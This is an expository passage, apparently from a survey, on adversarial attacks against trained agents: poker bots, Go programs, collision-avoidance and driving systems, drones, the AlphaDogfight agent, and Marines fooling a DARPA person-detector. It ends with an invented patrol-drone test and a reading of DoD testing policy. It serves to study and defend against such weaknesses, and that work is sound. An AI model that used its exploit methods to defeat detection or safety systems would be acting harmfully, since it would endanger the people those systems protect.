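For example, if a player has a 40% chance of winning a pot of 10 chips and a call costs 4, the expected value of calling is $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 4 = 1.6$ chips, so calling is better than folding.

Lisý and Bowling tested bots that had entered the annual computer poker competition. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750, because it pays the big blind (1,000) half the time and the small blind (500) the other half. These are the bots' losses to the local best response under three settings:

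| Bot | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker may use 56 bet sizes | Attacker may use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every bot, in its worst setting, lost more than four times as much as it would have by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, with average losses of only 12 and 17. Slumbot also beat Act1 head to head but lost more to the attacker.

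The settings matter so much because the attacker is greedy. If it can bet from the start, it bets too early, and the bot folds hands on which it could have lost more. The attacker did best when it only checked or called in the first two rounds. Another bot distinguished every possible hand but planned for only a few bet sizes. Against that bot, the attacker lost 536 per hand when limited to the same sizes, whereas a true best response with those sizes would have won 90. With 56 sizes in the last two rounds, the attacker won 2,403.

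These bots were not neural networks. Their algorithm approached an equilibrium of a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed few bet sizes, so the guarantee didn't apply to real poker. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the merging of similar hands.

### Learned best responses

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with a neural network and a tree search, so the same attacker could learn many games. In the 2022 version of their work, the attacker achieved 98% of the available gain against a random player in Leduc poker and 99% against a player who always calls in simplified no-limit hold'em. It found 94.9% to 99.9% of the exact exploitability of approximate equilibrium policies in small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding game, and Scotland Yard, a pursuit game.

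Against a reproduction of Slumbot, the learned attacker won 1,259 per hand. The local best response won only 522 and 763 when it could act freely throughout the hand, but it won far more than the learned attacker once Lisý and Bowling had tuned it manually. An attacker that works in many games can therefore miss most of the weakness in one of them.

Timbers and colleagues attacked two Go-playing versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, with each version searching 800 positions per move. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between the two, but the attacker beat it in about 40% of games, compared with 20% for the weaker version. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the more exploitable one.

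The attacker improved greatly when it trained first against a victim that hardly searched, then against victims that searched more and more. Timbers and colleagues put its win rate with this curriculum at around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. They estimate that at that setting AlphaZero plays at least as well as a top-200 professional. Like the passing attack on KataGo, these wins depended on how computers score dead stones.

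### Training against a population

If self-play fails because the opponents are too similar, a more varied set of opponents should help. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by simulating training with populations of their sampled agents. Small populations cycled, but in almost all the real games, training converged on the strongest agents once the population passed a critical size. In a large game, nobody can calculate that size without searching the whole game tree.

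Czempin and Gleave tested population training against newly trained attackers, which gave a lower bound on exploitability. Their victim trained against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting points. Each opponent trained for as long as the victim, so the total amount of training was $n + 1$ times the victim's alone.

In Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam, self-play victims trained for 25 million steps, but new attackers needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform them. Attackers could also outperform victims trained with 80 opponents, but needed almost twice as long. That defence required 81 times as much training as self-play. In Simple Push, training with two opponents was enough to stop attackers that trained for as long as the victim, and adding more opponents made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest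 that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game offers.

They consider the extra cost acceptable when a developer can limit how often outsiders play the agent, which isn't possible with an open-source program like KataGo.

AlphaStar's league went further by training some opponents specifically to find weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares league training with policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly adds a best response to a mixture of earlier policies. Almost all the resulting agents were harder to exploit than the agent both methods started from, as measured by PPO attackers trained until they stopped improving. But the starting agent had trained only in a single-player version of the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much either method improves on ordinary self-play.

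### Methods that aim for an equilibrium

*Counterfactual regret minimization*, the method behind the poker bots, records the regret at each decision, meaning how much more the player would have earned by acting differently. It then shifts towards the actions with the most regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its policies converges to an equilibrium. According to Lisý and Bowling, the program Cepheus used a method of this family to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em in 2015, using more than 900 processor-years of computation. The claim is based on measured exploitability, which can be computed for that game. Libratus, a later program in the same tradition, beat top professionals at the no-limit game, which is evidence of its strength. But strength can reveal little about exploitability, as the bots of 2016 show.

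DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it with an algorithm that changes the rewards to stop self-play from cycling. For player $i$ with opponent $j$, the new reward is

$$r'_i = r_i - \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\pi_j^{\text{ref}}(a_j)},$$

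where $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. A player pays for choosing an action more often than the reference does and gains when the opponent does so. In this modified game, learning settles at a single point. That point becomes the next reference, and repeating the process leads to an equilibrium of the original game.

The proof covers the exact procedure, while DeepNash approximates it with a neural network. Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as robust to opponents who try to exploit it, but also say that estimating a best response is computationally intractable in Stratego. They inferred its robustness from the theory and from its record of winning 42 of 50 ranked games against people and more than 97% of its games against other programs. KataGo would have passed an equivalent test in Go before anyone trained an attacker against it.

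*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a test of the same algorithm in a small three-player version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Trained attackers won about 1 unit per round against an agent from early in training and about 0.25 against later ones. More self-play therefore made the agent harder to exploit, but attackers could still profit against it.

Rudolph and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, computing exact exploitability in five games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. Across 7,000 training runs, methods derived from fictitious play, response oracles and regret minimization did no better than PPO and two similar algorithms in self-play, and neither did DeepNash's algorithm.

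In the successful PPO runs, the reward for random behaviour was larger than is usual in single-player tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, this reward pushes the player towards choosing each sign a third of the time, which dampens the cycle. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are alike, that they tested one version of each older approach, and that all the methods might improve with longer training. Still, the result makes it doubtful that switching to an equilibrium-seeking algorithm alone would protect a program like KataGo.

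Plain self-play also continues to produce very strong agents. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained one for a real-time strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to look for a reliable exploit and won only about a quarter of them. That result is more informative than DeepNash's 50 games against various people. But KataGo's weakness involving rings went unnoticed through years of play, and these scores can't replace testing against an attacker trained to beat the frozen agent.

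## Learned and human opponents against aircraft, vehicles and military sensors

In Go or StarCraft, any win within the rules counts. Tests of aircraft and cars need a narrower definition of a successful attack, because an attacker who doesn't mind crashing can nearly always cause a crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid it, so testers learn nothing about the car under test from the collision.

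### Searching for the likeliest near-collision

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing to replace the older TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, they tell the pilot to climb, descend or keep to a certain vertical speed. If both aircraft carry one, the systems exchange messages so that they don't send both pilots in the same vertical direction. The team looked for *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

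Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, trains a learner to choose the disturbances that the system has to cope with. In these simulations the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. A statistical model based on radar records of US air traffic gives the probability density $p(x \mid s)$ of each manoeuvre $x$ in situation $s$. The learner's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in a near-collision,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

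Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The learner uses the distance term to identify which failed attempts came close. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the learner first looks for any near-collision and then for the most probable one.

Suppose two sequences both end in a near-collision. One requires a violent dive with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other requires two ordinary turns with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The log terms are $\ln 0.0001 \approx -9.2$ and $2 \ln 0.1 \approx -4.6$, so training favors the turns. An attacker rewarded only for winning, like those trained against the humanoid robots, would get the same reward for either sequence.

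The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software that hides its internal state, so the learner could not save a situation and return to it later. Instead, it chose *seeds*, the numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so a version of Monte Carlo tree search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends seeds for this problem because the simulator has too many parts to control each one explicitly.

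The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In the two-aircraft tests, random sampling with the same computing time found none. The team chose starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble, and the learner then looked for the worst outcome, so the 18% is not an accident rate. An unsuccessful search also doesn't prove that a starting situation is safe.

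Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. These were among the main kinds:

- *Crossing during the pilot's delay.* The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one encounter, the aircraft swapped altitudes during those seconds. The pilot whom ACAS X had told to climb was now below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but too late.
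- *Flying against the instruction.* The pilot manoeuvred the wrong way before complying. ACAS X coped with most of these cases, and it usually took a very aggressive manoeuvre to defeat it.
- *Sudden manoeuvres.* Two aircraft were about to pass safely at different altitudes when one accelerated towards the other, leaving too little time to respond.
- *Contradictory messages among three aircraft.* The systems coordinate in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally it stays level while the others go above and below. In some encounters all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same vertical speed, so they never separated.

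The failure with contradictory messages is the most useful of these, because it comes from the system's own logic. It was also much more likely than some of the others, with a probability density of $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ for an encounter in which one aircraft was trapped between two others. These densities give a rough ranking but are not probabilities. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

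The team also ran the two systems side by side and rewarded the learner for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. Other studies had found that ACAS X lowered the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, but an average improvement doesn't rule out situations in which the older system is safer. ACAS X tends to warn later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

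The simulation had noise-free sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay. It also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the first instruction, which probably made sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. More fundamentally, the air traffic model describes pilots who don't want to collide, but a hostile pilot might choose the violent dive that the log term discourages. Adaptive stress testing is therefore well suited to finding accidents, but it could miss the easiest deliberate attack.

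Developers can test very few of these encounters in real flight. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), developmental flight tests use a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout. The version of ACAS X that directly replaces TCAS went through two major tests of this kind and a separate nine-month evaluation with flights across the United States.

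### Cars trained to cause collisions

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained a car to hit another car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Its reward at each step was

$$R_t = 200\,\eta - d,$$

where $\eta$ is 1 if the cars collide and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance between them. They attacked two cars, one with a policy from reinforcement learning and one that plans ahead using a model of its own motion. These are averages over 100 runs:

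| Car under attack | Training episodes the attacker needed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 470 | 22.44 seconds |
| Learned policy | 890 | 51.31 seconds |

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned policy is more resilient to direct collisions. The comparison supports this for one attacker in one simulator, but it doesn't show whether either car could have avoided the collisions. Nothing in the reward stops the attacker from ramming a car that can't avoid the collision. A car might also last longer just because it is faster.

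They describe two other attacker goals that the experiment did not include. One is to make the victim hit something else, with a penalty if the attacker itself collides. The other is to push the victim off its route by provoking its avoidance manoeuvres. Both are closer to an adversarial policy, because the attacker has to succeed by influencing the victim's own decisions.

*ARC* (2021) rules out unavoidable collisions by restricting the attacker, which drives in front of the car under test and tries to make that car rear-end it. Limits on the attacker's actions and states ensure that the tested car could always have avoided the crash, so any collision is the tested car's mistake. These limits suit a test of deliberate attacks better than a probability model does, because a hostile driver may do unlikely things. However, some of the mistakes found this way may come from manoeuvres that hardly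 ever happen in ordinary traffic.

More recent work has made the surrounding traffic hostile. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a driving agent that learned among cars following fixed rules. It then trains those cars to cause failures, and the agent performs worse. The bystander attack in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* cut the victim's success rate by 80% on a simulated highway and 40% at an intersection. The paper suggests that a company might use such an attack to make a rival brand's cars crash.

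These experiments give the victim simplified information about other cars. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) instead tests models that drive from camera images. It records a simulated drive, then reruns it with a nearby car on a physically plausible path chosen to cause trouble. An image generator turns the simulated scene into realistic street views for the model under test. The "real-world" in the paper's subtitle refers to these images, and the driving is still simulated. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that can send the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles. Its attacks include camouflage patterns on objects, which target the victim's perception.

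### Learned opponents on real drones

Learned opponents have flown against each other on real drones. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a pursuer to catch an evader, each flying a drone about 10 centimetres across and weighing about 40 grams. Over 13 generations, each new policy trained against frozen opponents from earlier generations and some simple hand-written controllers. One version used all these opponents equally often, while another used the difficult ones more often. A third method, from earlier work, used only the latest opponent.

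The team measured each method's success rates as pursuer and as evader against the other methods' final policies, and used the lower of the two as its score. In simulation, the method that favoured difficult opponents scored 0.59, the one that chose equally among opponents scored 0.40, and the one that used only the latest opponent scored 0.27. This agrees with the evidence from games that training against only the latest opponent leaves weaknesses.

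The researchers then flew the policies in a small indoor arena without retraining them. Of the 42 flights, 19 had learned policies on both drones:

| Pursuer's training | Evader's training | Flights | Captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring difficult opponents | Favouring difficult opponents | 5 | 5 |
| Favouring difficult opponents | All opponents equally | 5 | 2 |
| Favouring difficult opponents | Latest opponent only | 3 | 3 |
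| All opponents equally | Favouring difficult opponents | 3 | 1 |
| Latest opponent only | Favouring difficult opponents | 3 | 2 |

In the second row, the other three flights ended when a drone left the arena. Three to five flights per pairing are too few to confirm the ranking from simulation, but they show that both learned roles work on real drones.

The simulator also differed from the hardware in letting the two drones pass through each other. A capture in simulation required their centres to come within 10 centimetres. On the real drones, the propeller guards could touch before the drones were that close, so the team increased the capture distance to 15 centimetres.

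Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also designed the reward to discourage ramming. If the drones were closing at a speed $v$ above 1.5 metres per second, the pursuer's capture bonus was multiplied by

$$e^{-3(v - 1.5)}.$$

A capture at 2.5 metres per second therefore earned only about 5% of the full bonus. In 24 recorded captures on real drones, the median closing speed was 0.73 metres per second and the highest was 1.68. Without this term, the pursuer might have learned a faster and more destructive way to win.

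Three other projects have put competitively trained policies on real drones:

- In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real pursuer chased an evader that existed only in a computer.
- *AgilePE* (2026) reports preliminary flights with policies from self-play. Its evader learned to get behind a scripted pursuer and circle there, taking advantage of how slowly the pursuer turned.
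- For *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers flew learned racing policies in an indoor arena. A human pilot who knew the course also took part, after two hours of practice.

The evader in *AgilePE* comes closest to a non-strategic exploit, since its circling relies on one specific weakness in the pursuer. But there appears to be no published case in which researchers froze a finished drone or car policy and then trained a new attacker to defeat it on real hardware. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues also used motion-capture cameras to locate the drones precisely, as did the interception and racing projects. A drone that had to find its opponent with its own sensors might fail in ways that could not have appeared in these flights.

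### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, an AI agent from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, an eight-team contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, then veered away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. The pilot, call sign Banger, never fired a shot.

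Air Force and Navy training contests normally forbid this tactic. The Center for Public Integrity reports that pilots may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The distance helps prevent accidents and also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at close range may fly into the debris.

Heron's agent was not an adversarial policy. It had not trained against Banger, and it had 213 kills and 16 deaths against the other teams' agents, so it was good at the task as the simulator defined it. The unusual tactic probably came from that definition. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain that the simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second at distance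 $d$ in feet was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500},$$

which gives 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. It made no difference which way the opponent was facing.

Pope and colleagues built Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second and also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 instructor course. The agent switched between three policies. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent, where the opponent can't shoot back. The rewards for the other two didn't depend on the opponent's direction, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. By contrast, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a larger reward for a kill the closer the attacker is to directly behind the target. Whether an agent learns head-on attacks therefore depends heavily on how its designers set the rewards.

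The tactic still matters because a real enemy would not have to obey the training rules that forbid it. Those rules may also have contributed to Banger's defeat, since pilots who never practise against head-on attacks lack experience of them, much as KataGo had little experience of large rings. Verdict reports that after four losses, Banger said the standard things fighter pilots do were not working. Banger tried evasive manoeuvres and survived longer, but still lost the fifth round. According to DIGIT, Heron's agent could not adapt either, because the contest's rules did not let the agents learn from their missions. Five rounds gave Banger little chance to find a weakness in the agent, whereas the people who beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots had far more attempts between them.

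Debris would still be dangerous in a real war. Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose in the simulator: taking too much damage from the opponent or flying below 1,000 feet. So an agent was not penalized for flying through wreckage. A human pilot would have good reason to avoid it, but the operator of a cheap uncrewed aircraft might accept losing it to bring down a fighter jet.

It is less clear whether a real aircraft could aim well enough. The cone was only two degrees wide, so at 2,000 feet the nose had to point within about 35 feet of the opponent's centre. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who commentated on the trials, called the agent's aim "superhuman". But according to Aviation Today (2020), he also cautioned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat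 training, where an aircraft never has perfect information about its opponent. Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* reports that a representative of Heron acknowledged the set-up disadvantaged the human pilot. DARPA officials told viewers that the trials covered only a simple one-on-one gunfight, according to Breaking Defense (2020).

So an enemy might well copy the decision to attack head-on, especially with uncrewed aircraft, but could not count on matching the agent's accuracy. Repeating the fights with noisy sensors and a penalty for debris would show how much of the advantage remains. Such a test would probably need many repetitions, because Pope and colleagues found that identical networks running on different graphics processors gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million, which over a whole fight was sometimes enough to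 change the winner. They had to round the numbers to get consistent results.

### Marines who got past a robot

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how US Marines defeated a DARPA robot that was meant to detect people. The book is the original published source and relies on what others told Scharre about the test. Business Insider gives a detailed account, based on passages that a journalist at *The Economist* posted on Twitter.

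At the end of a training course, eight Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and each tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Scharre's explanation is that the AI had learned to detect humans walking.

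Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* says the test was part of Squad X, a DARPA programme to give infantry squads AI and autonomous systems. The think tank CNAS republished the article under the same title (Hauptman, 2023), so the two are not independent sources. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) confirms that the programme ran field tests with Marines at Twentynine Palms in California, although this test may have taken place elsewhere.

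The Marines defeated the robot's perception system, which failed to recognise that a person was there at all. KataGo, by contrast, receives the exact position of every stone and then chooses a bad move. The Marines' test therefore provides little evidence about how an agent would decide once it had detected an opponent. But like an adversarial policy, their method used only actions open to anyone nearby.

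The Marines also needed no learning algorithm. According to Task & Purpose, they worked out in a single day that they could get past a system trained to identify humans by not looking human. A learned attacker could have found the same trick only if its simulator had included cardboard boxes and somersaults and reproduced the detector's response to them.

Eight people are too few to measure how often these disguises work, especially since some approached in pairs. A useful follow-up would have Marines approach the robot many times both normally and in disguise. If the robot also missed people walking up normally, its fault would be more general than a weakness to boxes and branches.

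## What a learned red force can and cannot show in a test

The Marines who got past DARPA's robot acted as a *red force*, the side that plays the enemy in a military test or exercise. A learned red force does the same job with trained AI agents, which can make millions of attempts in simulation. Gleave and colleagues recommended adversarial policies as a way to find unexpected failures, even in systems that no enemy is likely to attack. How much such a test shows depends heavily on whether the attacker wins.

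### What follows from a win

A win by the red force proves that legal actions can make the system fail. One recorded win is enough, even if the attacker is otherwise weak, because the recording contains the sequence of actions that led to the failure.

The proof requires that the attacker used only actions a real opponent could take, that the system ran the same software and settings as the version in service, and that the simulator was accurate in every respect the win depended on.

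The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a learner that plays millions of games in a simulator will find the simulator's errors as well as the system's. For example, the guns in the AlphaDogfight Trials fired no bullets, and the simulated pursuit drones could fly through each other. A tester often can't tell from a simulated win alone whether it exploited an error in the simulator or in the system. Replaying the win on real hardware would settle the question, and replaying it in a second simulator built by a different team would help.

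The first premise fails when testers place the system directly in a bad situation. In 2022, Lan and colleagues added two chosen moves to the board, which made KataGo play badly when it used little search. Wang and colleagues object that KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so the altered input implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They argue that an attacker who could force that move could also have forced KataGo to resign. A red force that must reach every situation through play avoids this objection.

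A red-force win is also weak evidence of how often the system would fail in normal use, because the attacker was looking for the failure. Estimating that rate requires a model of how likely each disturbance is, as in adaptive stress testing.

### What follows from a failed search

Suppose an attacker plays 50 games and loses them all. If its true win rate is $p$ and the games are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest win rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of

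$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

If an attacker loses 50 games in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it wins less than about 6% of its games. After $n$ straight losses, this upper bound is about $3/n$, and getting it below 1% takes 299 losses in a row. Tseng and colleagues report Clopper-Pearson intervals, which also have a lower limit and are slightly more conservative. For no wins in 50 games, their upper limit is 7.1%.

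The calculation assumes that the games are independent. If the simulator, the attacker and the system all behave identically on every run, 50 games from the same starting point provide no more information than one.

Even when the calculation is valid, it covers only one attacker. A retrained KataGo never lost to the original cyclic attacker, but it lost 92% of its games after that attacker had trained further. The extra training took 8% as much computation as the defence, according to Tseng and colleagues.

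To learn about attackers that don't exist yet, a tester has to count training runs instead of games. Let $q$ be the chance that one run of the training method produces a successful attacker. If $k$ independent runs all fail, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

With five failed attackers, $q$ could still be as high as 45%, even if each of them lost thousands of games. Bringing that upper bound below 10% takes 29 failed attackers. $q$ also describes only one training method with one budget. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, several attackers got stuck in training before a later one succeeded.

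All testing relies to some extent on looking for faults and not finding them, and a failed search is informative if the searcher is known to be good at finding them. Testers can check this by training the red force against a copy of the system with a planted weakness, or against an old version with a known one. If nine out of ten attackers find that weakness but none finds one in the real system, that is decent evidence that the real system has no weakness as easy to find, though it may still have ones that are harder to find.

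Proving that no attack exists requires a different method from training an adversary. Gleave and colleagues mention techniques that formally verify a controller or search for counterexamples, but say these are practical only in simple environments where the adversary can vary few things. Adversarial policies give no formal guarantee, but they can test systems in much more complex tasks.

### Why the attacker settles on the cheapest blunder

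Rewarding an attacker only for winning doesn't encourage it to find a second way to win. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward first, and once the attacker wins nearly every game, its reward can hardly increase. The test then covers a narrow part of the system's behaviour, usually the blunder that was easiest to find.

A learned red force's first successful attack can hide more serious weaknesses. The passing attack on KataGo won without testing how KataGo defends a large group of stones. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack, which exploits that defense, only after they had patched the passing weakness. A tester who had stopped after the first attack would have fixed only a minor fault and missed this serious one.

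A learned red force's win rate does not measure the tested system's tactical skill. A drone that loses to the red force every time may be excellent or terrible against ordinary opponents, so testers need to run it against them as well.

The red force is right to start with the blunder that is easiest to exploit, because an enemy would use it too. So it makes sense to fix that blunder first, but not to stop there, since the enemy will also look for the next one. Repeating the search does not always find new kinds of failure. It did with the humanoid runner, but the attackers in the nine Go rounds kept returning to rings.

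Testers can sometimes look for a second weakness before the first is patched. They can score any use of the known trick as a loss for the attacker, or start from an attacker that hasn't learned it yet, as Tseng and colleagues did when they found the gift attack.

### An invented test of a patrol drone

The following test and its numbers are invented. An unarmed drone guards a fenced fuel depot at night. It raises the alarm once its camera has followed the same person for five seconds. An intruder wins by reaching the fuel tank within an hour without triggering the alarm. In earlier tests, the engineers used scripted intruders that started at random times from random points on the fence, and these won 6% of runs.

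The testers freeze the drone's software and train five attackers from different random starting points, then evaluate each one over 200 runs. After each of the first two rounds, the engineers patch the drone and the testers train five new attackers against the patched version.

| Round | How the best attackers won | Win rate of each attacker | Win rate of scripted intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spinning round every few steps | 98%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 2% | 6% |
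| 2 | Luring the drone down until its battery ran low | 88%, 71%, 64%, 9%, 0% | 6% |
| 3 | Running in while the drone was on the far side | 31%, 28%, 24%, 22%, 19% | 11% |

In round 1, the drone's tracking software treated anyone who turned round as a new person and restarted its five-second count. The engineers fixed this, and the five old attackers then lost all 1,000 runs against the patched drone. If the test had ended there, the patch would have looked like a complete success.

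The new attackers in round 2 stepped in and out of a shadow near the fence. Each time, the drone descended for a closer look, and climbing back up used a lot of power. When it left to recharge, the intruder walked in. One attacker lost all 200 of its runs, which puts that attacker's win rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. But another attacker, trained the same way against the same drone, won 88% of its runs.

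The engineers then allowed the drone to descend only once for each object it noticed. This stopped the trick but made the drone worse at recognising people from a distance, so the scripted intruders won 11% of runs, up from 6%.

In round 3, the attackers waited until the drone was far away and then ran, much as a burglar would. This exposed an ordinary tactical fault, a patrol route that was too regular. The scripted intruders had not exposed it because they set off at random times. The fault had been there since round 1, but attackers that could win 98% of the time by spinning did not need to exploit it.

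The third round's 31% may not be the worst the drone can do. More attackers, or the same ones with more training, might find a better attack.

### Whether an absurd-looking win should count

An engineer might dismiss the spinning intruder as an artefact of the test, as many Go players dismissed the passing attack. The argument for doing so is that real enemies don't get millions of practice runs against a frozen copy of the system, and they risk their lives or equipment on each attempt. Every patch also takes time and can make the system worse at its normal job, as the second patch did to the invented drone.

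The opposite view is that these strange wins are the most valuable results of the test, because testers could not have learned about them from ordinary opponents, which can reveal how a system handles sensible behaviour. Every copy of the software has the same weakness, so a trick that beats one drone may beat a whole fleet at once. Using an exploit can also be much easier than finding it, as people showed when they learned the Go attack from game records.

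The number of attempts an enemy gets is probably the sceptics' strongest point, but that number depends on the war, and the Marines who fooled DARPA's robot needed only a day. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, though CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on individual drones. If autonomous drones were used on that scale, an enemy would have many chances to observe identical copies and recover damaged ones.

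A silly appearance is therefore a poor reason to ignore an attack. The spinning intruder looks silly because the trick would never work on a human guard, but it may still work on the drone. Tseng and colleagues' standard of human robustness is more useful, and they intend it for AI agents in general as well as Go programs. By that standard, nobody can excuse a failure as unavoidable if an ordinary person in the system's place would easily have avoided it.

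### What US policy requires

US policy on autonomous weapons offers another standard for deciding which attacks count. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2023 version is the most recent one before a rewrite ordered in 2026.

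The Department of Defense had already included adaptive adversaries in the 2012 version, but it added the phrase about countermeasures in 2023. Scharre (2023) points out that it also softened the requirement from testing to "ensure" this performance to testing for "sufficient confidence" in it. A test could meet the softer requirement, but it could not ensure that a system has no weaknesses, because a search can fail to find weaknesses that exist. The directive sets no figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

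It also doesn't define "adaptive", "realistic" or "practicable". On a natural reading, "adaptive" means that replaying old attackers against a patched system isn't enough, because a real enemy would change its methods too. "Practicable" rules out attacks that no enemy could carry out, but neither term rules out an attack just because it looks absurd.

The definition of failure supports this reading because it covers any inability to perform as intended. The possible causes it lists include decoys, other enemy actions and unanticipated battlefield situations. A weapon that stops working because someone behaves strangely in front of it has failed under this definition.

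The directive focuses particularly on *unintended engagements*, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its operators did not mean to target. A red force rewarded only for getting past a weapon may never search for ways to cause them. Testers would also need attackers rewarded for making the weapon fire at the wrong target, because an enemy might want that outcome. In June 2026, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the defence secretary whether the department had assessed if adversaries seek to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine US access and basing. An attacker with this aim could succeed even if it lost its own vehicle.

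Several other provisions affect how testers should respond to an exploit:

- Before a weapon enters service, testing must have shown that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This suits the evidence from Go, where retraining stopped known attacks fairly cheaply.
- Changes made after the first operational tests need further testing to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features. A patch like the invented drone's second one might pass this check, because it made the drone less effective without necessarily making it less safe.
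- A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, or the countermeasures expected from an enemy, differ substantially from those already approved. The directive doesn't specify whether a trick discovered by a red force counts as an expected countermeasure.

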